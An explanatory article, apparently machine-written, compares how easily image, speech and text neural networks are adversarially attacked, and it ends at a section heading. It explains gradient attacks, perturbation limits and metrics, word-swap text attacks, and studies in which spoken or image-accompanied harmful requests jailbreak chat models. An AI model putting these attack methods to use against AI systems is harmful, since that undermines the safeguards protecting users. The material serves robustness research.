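# Do image, speech and text neural networks differ in how easily they are attacked?

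## What an adversarial attack is and what "safer" can mean

An adversarial attack gives a neural network an input designed to make it fail. In the textbook case, a faint pattern is added to a photograph, and the network reports a different object even though a person sees no change. Researchers have produced similar failures with recordings and sentences. This raises the question of whether image networks are easier to attack than speech or text networks.

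Published answers conflict. Several surveys say that text is harder to attack than images, while different papers on chat models have named images, sound or text as the weak point. Much of the conflict arises because these papers use "attack", "success" and "safer" to mean different things.

### What goes in and what comes out

The kind of input a network takes is its modality. Four sorts of network matter for the comparison.

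| Network | Input | Output | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A grid of pixel values | One label from a fixed list | A wrong label |
| Speech recogniser | A waveform, stored as a long series of amplitudes | A transcript | A wrong transcript |
| Text classifier | A sentence or document | One label, such as "spam" | A wrong label |
| Chat model | Text, and in many models images and sound | Free text | A wrong answer, or a harmful one |

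Pixels and amplitudes are numbers on a fine scale, so an attacker can shift each of them by a tiny amount. A text network splits a sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary (a short word, or a piece of a long one). It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is the vector of numbers it uses in its computations. An attacker who can only type can't shift those numbers by a tiny amount and has to swap one token for another.

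Some developers build multimodal chat models by attaching an image or sound encoder to a finished text model. Others train a single model, usually called an omni-model, on text, images and sound together.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input built to make a network fail although a person would still read, hear or see it correctly. The usual formal definition for images, which *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) sets out, replaces the person with a distance. Take a classifier $f$, an original image $x$ and a wrong label $y'$ that the attacker wants. A changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

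$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, the largest change the attacker may make. The assumption is that if $\epsilon$ is small enough, people will still see the same object.

That substitution works less well for text. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, describe a check of several popular methods for altering sentences. A significant portion of the altered sentences no longer had their original correct label, or human raters disagreed about what the label should be. A network that changes its answer on such a sentence may well be right to do so, and counting the case as a successful attack makes text networks look weaker than they are. (Finding units in which a change to a sentence and a change to a picture are the same size is a problem of its own.)

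Every result also depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute how each part of the input affects the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but can submit inputs and see the outputs, or build an attack on another model and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test.

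The attacker's goal matters as much as their knowledge. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack forces one chosen output. This makes a large difference for a speech recogniser, because a single misheard word may be enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must make a whole chosen sentence appear in the transcript. Comparing an untargeted result on images with a targeted result on speech will therefore make image networks look weaker simply because the image attack had an easier goal.

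The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them. A fair test of any defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 published defences with such attacks. So a low attack success rate against a defended network is weak evidence that the network is safe until someone has tried an adaptive attack on it.

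All of these definitions fit chat models less well. A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. It need not resemble any harmless original, and when it doesn't, a perturbation limit can't be applied. Some tests do not disguise the input at all. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) turned harmful questions into speech with a text-to-speech program, played them to five chat models and counted the harmful answers. They report the result as an attack success rate, the same term image papers use when they measure the effect of carefully computed noise.

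### Two rates and their denominators

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried.

Suppose an image classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attacker then makes it mislabel 630 of those 900. The attack success rate is 630/900, or 70%, and robust accuracy is 270/1,000, or 27%. Now suppose a text classifier labels 600 of 1,000 sentences correctly, and an attacker makes it mislabel 420 of those 600. The attack success rate is again 70%, but robust accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%. The two networks are equally safe when measured by attack success rate, but the image classifier is safer when measured by robust accuracy, only because it made fewer mistakes before the attack.

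Robust accuracy can only be measured against a fixed right answer, which free text seldom has. Wang and colleagues say that robustness is less well defined for free text. Papers on jailbreaks therefore tend to report attack success rates, often using a second model to judge which answers are harmful. The judge can also differ between papers.

The success rate also depends on how many tries are counted. Yang and colleagues asked each of 350 questions five times and computed the rate both per attempt and per question, counting a question as a success if at least one of its five answers was harmful. Averaged over the four open models tested, spoken questions succeeded in 51% of attempts and on 69% of questions. Typed versions of the same questions, with similar instructions around them, succeeded in 36% of attempts and on 52% of questions. Speech was less safe by both measures, but a reader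 who compared the per-attempt rate for speech with the per-question rate for text would see 51% against 52% and wrongly conclude that modality made no difference.

### The first demonstrations

NIST dates adversarial attacks on images to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradient methods to build adversarial examples. For text, it credits Jia and Liang with a pioneering attack in 2017 that misled question-answering systems with a distracting sentence, although researchers had already shown in 2004 how to evade simpler spam filters. For speech, Carlini and Wagner made recordings in 2018 that sounded very much like the originals but that a speech recogniser transcribed as any text they chose. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Carlini and a different group of colleagues used adversarial inputs to make multimodal chat models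 produce harmful text.

The order of the research matters for the rankings because researchers designed the early attack methods for image networks and then judged text networks partly by how poorly those methods suited text.

### The rival rankings

The oldest ranking rates text as safer than images. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) calls adversarial examples for text and code "significantly more challenging" to generate than those for images and sound, and *Semantic Stealth* (2024) makes the same claim about text and images.

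The argument that text is harder to attack than images is partly computational. On an image, the attacker computes the gradient of the network's error, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error most, and changes the pixels slightly in that direction. On text, the same step usually leads to a point in the embedding space that matches no token. The attacker then has to search through possible word substitutions, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of ten substitutes, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ versions. The argument also rests on how people read. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) points out that readers usually notice a changed word, and that one word can alter what a sentence means.

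I̶t does not follow that text networks resist attack.

Attackers don't need to try every version of a text, so the huge number of versions doesn't stop them. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes TextFooler, which finds the words that most influence a prediction and greedily swaps them for words of similar meaning, with high success rates. The 2018 paper on discrete attacks also proves that, for two classes of text classifier, the attacker's problem is submodular, which means that each further replacement adds less than the one before. If extra replacements also never hurt the attacker, a greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed share of the best possible effect. The point about visibility is stronger, but it depends on whether the attacker needs to hide the changes. A spammer, for example, only needs the message to get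 past the filter and remain readable to the recipient.

Adding a picture to a harmful instruction made one chat model much more likely to give a harmful answer but had little effect on another. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 750 harmful instructions, first as text alone and then with a picture attached. Gemini Pro Vision's share of harmful answers rose from 0% with text alone to 23.3% with a blank picture and 30.7% with a harmful one. GPT-4V's share was 4.8% with text alone, 3.9% with a blank picture and 7.2% with a harmful one. The drop from 4.8% to 3.9% amounts to seven answers, too few to show that a blank picture made GPT-4V safer.

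Yang and colleagues use the same metaphor for sound, based on the gap between their results for spoken and typed questions. Their results also include an exception, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the questions in either form. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the vulnerability of omni-models back to text. They found that jailbreaks written as text and then spoken aloud worked about as well as attacks designed for sound, and often better.

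These findings can all be true at once. Li and colleagues compared typed instructions with and without a picture. Yang and colleagues compared typed questions with spoken ones, and Chen and colleagues mostly studied where a successful spoken attack comes from. None of the three studies compared text, images and sound on the same test.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a model that takes several kinds of input inherits the vulnerabilities of all of them, which increases the threat. They do not name a weakest modality. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) attribute this inheritance to the encoder for each modality, which often comes from a model trained on that modality alone and keeps that model's weaknesses. Of the 65 studies they count of attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.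 These counts are not a sound basis for ranking the modalities, because one with few published attacks may be safe or may just have been studied less.

### Three readings of "no modality is safer"

It is hard to find a published source that states outright that no modality is safer than the others. NIST comes fairly close by describing its taxonomy of attacks as independent of modality and listing attacks on image, text, audio and video models. But NIST is describing which attacks exist, which leaves open how often they work. The claim that no modality is safer can mean at least three things, and refuting each would take different evidence.

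**Every modality can be broken.** A counterexample would be a network for one modality that is accurate enough for real use and keeps nearly all of its accuracy under adaptive attacks with a realistic perturbation limit. A proof of robustness would be stronger evidence than a failed attack. Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input, gives such proofs for image classifiers, but NIST notes that they typically cover only a subset of the test inputs, and how many depends on the size of the perturbation. This reading is the easiest to defend but the least useful for choosing between systems, because it doesn't distinguish a system that takes a minute to break from one that takes a year.

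**It is hard to argue that all modalities are exactly equally easy to break, even within one model.** One well-matched comparison with a large gap would be enough to disprove it. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) provides a possible example, in which the same gradient attack on a single model, applied to one modality at a time, did more damage through some modalities than through others. The match is imperfect because it holds for the numerical features inside the model, and equal changes there need not look or sound equal to a person. The jump in Gemini Pro Vision's harmful answers is further evidence against strict equality.

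**The order of the modalities changes with the threat model, so no ranking is stable.** It would count against this claim if one modality came out weakest across many models, whether or not the attacker had the weights, whether the attack was targeted or untargeted, and under both tight and loose limits. It would support the claim if the order reversed when one of those conditions changed. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that in two families of open models, switching to the variant that reasons before it answers can reverse the order of text and audio. Because the model changed and the attacker did not, this result supports the slightly different claim that modality alone does not fix the order.

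Yang and colleagues show how much the attack alone can change a score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had refused nearly every spoken question when no attack was used, gave harmful answers in 70.67% of cases under an attack designed for speech, though on a different set of questions. The researchers had no equally specialised text attack for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether the ranking of speech and text changed or only the success rates. Testing the third reading requires pairs of results that differ in only one condition, so the attacker must be equally free to change a picture, a recording and a sentence.

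## Setting a comparable limit on changes to pictures, recordings and sentences

No single unit measures changes to pictures, recordings and sentences. Image researchers limit how far pixel values may move, speech researchers limit how loud the added sound may be, and text researchers limit the number of edits or require a minimum similarity score. Papers on chat models often let the attacker add any text. The fairest available comparison is to ask people whether they still see, hear or read the altered input correctly. Limits of this kind can change results a great deal. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that stricter limits on meaning and grammar cut one text attack's success rate from about 90% to about 10%.

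### Pictures: the largest change and the total change

A colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually between 0 and 255. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number, the two usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any one number in the input, and image papers use it most often. L2 measures the total change.

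L2 and L-infinity limits allow different changes to a picture. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Moving every number by 8 gives an L2 change of 8√3072, or about 443. Turning a single black pixel white gives 255√3, or about 442. An L2 limit of 444 therefore allows either a faint pattern over the whole picture or one white dot, while an L-infinity limit of 8 allows only the pattern.

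An L2 limit also becomes stricter as pictures get larger. A limit of 443, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, lets each color value change by only about 1.1 levels. The same L2 limit in two image papers can therefore give attackers very different amounts of freedom.

### Recordings: decibels and masking

Speech researchers often state the size of a change in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB is a tenfold difference in amplitude. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compare the largest change with the loudest sample in the recording:

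$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measures the loudness of a change relative to the original recording, in decibels. A more negative number means a quieter change. The changes in its attack on a speech recogniser averaged −31 dB, which the paper compares to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

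The same formula can convert a pixel limit to decibels. Image researchers often let each pixel value change by up to 8 of 255 levels, and 20 log₁₀(8/255) is −30.1 dB. This is almost the same as the figure for recordings, but the two measure different things.

The pixel figure of −30.1 dB is relative to full scale, the largest value a pixel can have, while Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB is relative to the loudest sample in each recording. If a quiet recording peaks at a tenth of full scale, their −31 dB is −51 dB relative to full scale. The pixel figure is also a limit set in advance, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for the quietest change that worked and reported the average. Their 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, which is equivalent to pixel changes from about 45 levels down to between 1 and 2.

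Even with a shared reference point, changes of the same decibel level would not be equally noticeable in a recording and a picture. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, describes a change of up to 500 units per sample as "fairly perceptible". If the samples are 16-bit numbers, which run up to about 32,768, that change is −36 dB relative to full scale, which is smaller than the −30.1 dB pixel limit but still audible.

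The peak measure depends only on the largest change, so a single click and a continuous hiss can have the same peak even though they sound very different. L-infinity has a similar weakness for pictures. It gives a pattern the same value on a clear sky, where people notice it easily, as on gravel.

A loud sound can hide quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, as when a television drowns out crickets (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2021). This effect is called masking. To set a limit based on it, researchers find the strongest frequencies in a recording and estimate how much each one raises the threshold of hearing at nearby frequencies. They combine these estimates with the quietest sound a person can hear in silence to limit how loud a change can be at each frequency. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) takes its hearing model from the MPEG audio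 standard and explains that researchers adopted masking because the early decibel limits only approximated human hearing.

Listening tests show that a measure can match human judgement better for some added sounds than for others. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), which attacks systems that identify speakers, compares several measures with human ratings of sound quality. Ratings improved as added noise became quieter relative to the speech, but they did not closely follow the loudness of added environmental sounds. For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips to argue that researchers need a measure closer to human judgement.

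Another test is whether people still understand the words. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) reports an experiment in which listeners transcribed original recordings and versions with commands hidden by masking. Their error rates did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence that the speech stayed intelligible, but a listener can transcribe a sentence correctly and still notice something odd in the background.

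### Sentences: edits, synonyms and similarity scores

Researchers can limit attacks on text by capping the number of characters or words that change, restricting replacements to a list of synonyms, or requiring the new sentence to score above a minimum similarity to the original. To calculate the score, they use a network to turn each sentence into a vector, then take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Some researchers also check the new sentence's grammar.

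Limiting the number of edits does little to ensure that a sentence keeps its meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet, which is a single edit. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found that the number of altered words in film and service reviews had no measurable effect on whether readers recognised a review as positive or negative. However, reviews with more altered words looked more suspicious and were less clear.

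Synonym lists can include words with opposite meanings. Researchers often build these lists by looking for words with nearby embeddings, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have nearby embeddings. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked* that this can put "good" close to "bad". Some attacks reduce the problem by using embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart.

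It is possible to write all these limits as one formula. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* does this by replacing the image norm in the definition of an adversarial example with any distance $d$ that suits the input:

$$d(x, x') \le \gamma.$$

For images, the distance $d$ between the original and changed input can be L2 or L-infinity. For text, the paper uses two distances at once, one between the embeddings of the original and changed sentences and one between the probabilities a language model gives them. The limits aren't comparable even though they share a formula, because $d$ and the limit $\gamma$ have different units for each kind of input.

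The same paper applies the formula to DNA, where an exact limit exists. A cell reads DNA in groups of three letters, and several groups can code for the same protein building block. An attacker can swap these groups without changing the protein, so the researchers set the distance to zero. Swaps affecting about a tenth of the letters cut one network's accuracy at recognising genes from 94.6% to 8.9%.

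DNA, like text, consists of separate symbols, and that didn't protect the gene classifier from attack. But text is harder to test fairly because few words are perfect synonyms, so researchers need people to judge whether a word swap was acceptable.

### When people check whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues examined two synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

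These averages show that both attacks fell short overall, but not how many examples failed. For grammar, however, Morris and colleagues report that an automatic checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. Some of the changes in meaning were obvious. In one film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new answer.

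The researchers then set stricter limits on TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejected replacements that introduced grammar errors. They used human ratings to choose both similarity thresholds. They tested the attack on BERT, a widely used text network from Google, which they had trained on five tasks.

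| Task | Attack success rate, original limits | Attack success rate, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Service reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same question, in more varied text (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review tasks, the average meaning rating rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. The threshold for replacement words caused most of the fall in success. Removing only that threshold raised the success rate back to 53–87%. Removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points.

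The limits affected the success rate much more than the method of searching for replacements did. On the single-sentence task, using GeneticAttack's search in place of TextFooler's raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original limits, and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the stricter ones. TextFooler's inventors had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, but Morris and colleagues traced that advantage to TextFooler's looser limits.

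The lower figures probably understate BERT's vulnerability, because a high threshold also rejects good replacements. In one review, TextFooler succeeded by changing a "passable" film to a "presentable" one, which most readers would probably accept, but the stricter version found no successful attack on that review. Both versions also only swap words, while an attacker could rephrase the whole sentence. The original figures, however, probably overstate what an attacker can do while keeping the meaning. An image network that fails on half its inputs would look safer than BERT by the original figures and less safe by the stricter ones.

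The result also depends on what researchers ask people. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to label original and altered reviews as positive or negative. The altered reviews came from nine word-swapping attacks. People correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered reviews. The researchers count the other 28% of altered reviews as failures, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of that 28%.

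On this test, people labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews correctly, which was not significantly below the rate for originals. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably negative, so this result is consistent with the low meaning ratings that Morris and colleagues found. Label checks can be harder to pass on tasks that depend on small differences. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly on a dataset of question pairs, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

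The wording of the question put to human judges matters too. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, describes asking two judges per task whether an altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people tend to call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

The label check is the best of these tests for comparing text with images and speech, because it comes closest to the definition of an adversarial example. The equivalent test is transcription for speech and naming the object for pictures. In each case, researchers would also need to measure how often people make mistakes on unaltered inputs.

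A comparison should also consider whether people notice the changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected a computer of altering 60% of the attacked reviews, against 21% of the originals. Such suspicion would ruin a fake review meant to pass as genuine, but some attackers don't need to hide their changes. The comparison should therefore require hidden changes for all three kinds of input or for none.

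### Whether small changes are the right test for language

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska think there is a more fundamental problem than badly chosen thresholds. They think text researchers borrowed their definition of robustness from image research, and that it doesn't suit language. Under this definition, a network is robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every point within a small distance of that input.

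Critics of testing text networks with small changes to word embeddings make three main objections. Most points close to a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, so a network can fail the test because of an input that nobody could type. The test also covers too little, since a network that handles "the film was good" and "the film was nice" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". And if the embeddings of "good" and "bad" lie close together, the test can require the same answer for sentences with opposite meanings.

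An alternative for text is to change sentences by a rule of language, such as negation, and check whether the network still gives the right answer, even when the change alters that answer. A network passes if its average accuracy on the changed sentences is no more than a small margin below its usual accuracy.

The experiments support the complaint that small-change tests miss a lot. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small networks that labelled about 90% of ordinary film reviews correctly. On template sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm, the same networks scored between 40% and 56%, about as well as guessing between two labels. They also trained some networks to give the same answer throughout a small region around each embedding. This mostly didn't help, and in one type of network it cut accuracy on mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%. The clearest gain was on negation, where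 another type of network improved from 38% to 50%, still no better than guessing.

This argument faces a good objection when the aim is to compare attacks. An attacker looks for the one sentence that makes the network fail, whereas the proposed test averages over sentences that weren't chosen to mislead it. A network can therefore score well on average and still fail on many sentences. The average also isn't comparable to robust accuracy for images, because it involves no attack.

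The first and third objections also have practical answers. Researchers can restrict the test to real words and set similarity thresholds from human ratings, as Morris and colleagues did. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own definition includes word swaps as a special case. The second objection still stands, because a low success rate for word swaps shows only that a network resists word swaps. An attacker who is free to rephrase may do much better.

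### Counting the attacker's choices

Another way to compare limits is to count how many altered inputs each one allows. These counts are huge, so they are easier to state in bits, where each extra bit doubles the count.

| What the attacker may do | Number of possible inputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Move each value in a 32 by 32 colour picture by up to 8 levels | 17³⁰⁷² | about 12,560 |
| Move each sample in one second of sound by up to 100 units, at 16,000 samples per second | 201¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ | about 122,400 |
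| Swap up to 4 words in a 20-word sentence, with 10 synonyms for each | about 50 million | about 26 |
| Write 20 free tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 32,000²⁰ | about 299 |

The picture has 17 options per value because each can move up or down by as many as 8 levels or stay the same. (Values close to 0 or 255 have fewer options.) For the sentence, the attacker chooses which words to swap and then a synonym for each, so the count is

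$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k} 10^k = 49{,}609{,}201.$$

If the attacker could swap all 20 words instead of at most four, the count would rise from 26 bits to 69.

Text gives an attacker far fewer choices than images or sound in these figures, largely because of rules that researchers impose in their tests. Those rules don't bind someone attacking a chat model, who can usually write any text up to the maximum length the system accepts. Each token the attacker can choose freely adds about 15 bits, so a passage of roughly 840 tokens offers as many choices as the small picture.

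The number of bits an attacker controls also depends on where the attacker gains access. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compares choosing a token with directly changing the vector that a language model uses for it. In a small model with 512 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number, an attacker controls 8,192 bits by changing the vector and about 16 by choosing the token. Fort cautions that the model may not use all 16 bits of each number. Some multimodal models place vectors from a picture directly among the vectors for text, so adding a picture input can give an attacker much finer control over the model than typing does.

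Fort also proposes that the ease of an attack depends on how many bits the attacker controls for each bit of output. But the number of bits doesn't measure how many of the possible inputs work, and even 26 bits gives the attacker 50 million sentences to try.

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* gives a reason why some of those sentences are likely to succeed. Suppose that "definitely" happens to appear more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, purely by chance, while "certainly" does not. A classifier that learns this accident will lean towards "positive" when an attacker replaces "certainly" with "definitely", although the meaning stays the same. If a vocabulary has $V$ words with no real connection to either label, the expected number that look positive by chance is

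$$V\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \quad \sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\left(\frac{1}{D_0} + \frac{1}{D_1}\right).$$

Here $p$ is how often each word occurs, $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the numbers of words in the negative and positive training reviews, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold $\gamma$ is the minimum accidental difference, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies.

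Consider a vocabulary of 10,000 such words, each making up 0.005% of the text, and a million words of reviews split evenly between the two labels. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the formula gives about 385 words that appear at least 65% more often in positive reviews. The 20-word sentence has 200 possible single-word swaps, so if the synonyms are typical of these words, about eight swaps would push the classifier towards "positive". With ten million words of reviews, the expected number of misleading words in the whole vocabulary falls below one.

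This explanation assumes that the classifier has learned the accidental patterns. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word, certainly learns them, but we can only assume that neural networks do. Larger training sets would remove only the weaknesses that come from chance.

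## Measuring how easily image networks are attacked

An ordinary image classifier has almost no resistance to an attacker who has its weights. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image networks, also lists one undefended network. That network correctly labels 94.78% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best defended network on the leaderboard still labels 73.71% correctly under the same limit. Several defences once seemed to do better, but only because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks.

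### How a gradient attack works

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Developers measure its error on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ by a number called the loss, usually

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

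To train the network, developers calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a small change in each of the picture's colour values would affect the loss, and adjusts those values to increase the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ consists of the effects per unit change, one for each colour value.

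The simplest attack takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The attacker moves each value by the full limit $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. How strongly the loss responds to each value doesn't matter, because an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by moving any value less than $\epsilon$.

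The gradient is only accurate close to the picture for which the attacker calculated it, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the total change after step $t$ as

$$\delta^t = \mathrm{proj}_S\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x + \delta^{t-1}, y))\right),$$

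where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ moves any value that has gone past the limit back to it. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes direction on the way, the value comes back down.

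For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". To lower the score, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. All these changes push the same way, so the score falls by

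$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, the absolute weights add up to 153.6. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can then lower the score by about 4.8. If the logistic function converts scores to probabilities, a score of 3 gives "cat" a probability of 95%. The attack lowers the score to −1.8 and the probability to 14%. Changing each value by 5/255 would be enough to change the label.

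Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 8 levels at random, the score typically shifts by less than 0.1. The attack shifts it about 55 times as much (the square root of 3,072). For a 224 by 224 colour picture with weights of equal size, the ratio would be about 388. A network can therefore handle noisy pictures well and still fail under attack.

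Goodfellow and colleagues used this linear argument in 2014 to explain why attacks work on neural networks. These networks aren't linear overall, but many behave almost linearly over small distances, which is why even the one-step attack often succeeds. The same sum applies to an audio recording, where one second can hold 16,000 values.

### From the first attacks to today's large models

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that a single step could often replace the search. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 image attack again searched for the smallest change, minimizing its size together with a penalty for missing the target label. That same year Madry and colleagues made projected gradient descent the standard attack for changes within a fixed size limit, and trained networks to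 resist it.

Larger undefended models have also failed at small limits. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. It processes pictures with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. With a limit of 4 levels, LLaVA-1.5 scored 3.1 and 1.0 on two captioning tests and 0.0 on two question-answering tests. Versions developed with adversarial training did much better. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in its hardest test at 8 levels, where a model with the plain CLIP encoder scored 0, while models with adversarially trained encoders kept part of their scores.

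Outside researchers can run these white-box tests only on open models. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and a newer design may lose less accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision less than that of a LLaVA model. But Llama also started from a lower accuracy, so its score had less room to fall.

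Larger models and more training data do seem to make image networks harder to attack when the attacker doesn't use the weights. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models with coloured masks, added objects, image corruption and changes of artistic style. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. By the trend for data, going from 1.2 million training pictures to 22 billion lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. This may overstate the effect of data, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

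The lowest rate was 10.3%, for the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. We can't infer much from that figure about a gradient attack, because Zimmerli and colleagues didn't limit how much pixels could change or search for the change that would hurt each model most. They also tested one of the masks on six people, who labelled more than 93% of the masked pictures correctly at every strength, although they had only ten classes to choose from.

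DINOv2 also did comparatively well in a test that used gradients. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors that try to tell AI-made pictures from real ones. Against a detector built on DINOv2, projected gradient descent and the paper's own attack each succeeded at most 62% of the time. We can't tell from failed attacks whether DINOv2 is tougher or these two attacks suit it badly.

### How a weak attack makes a network look safe

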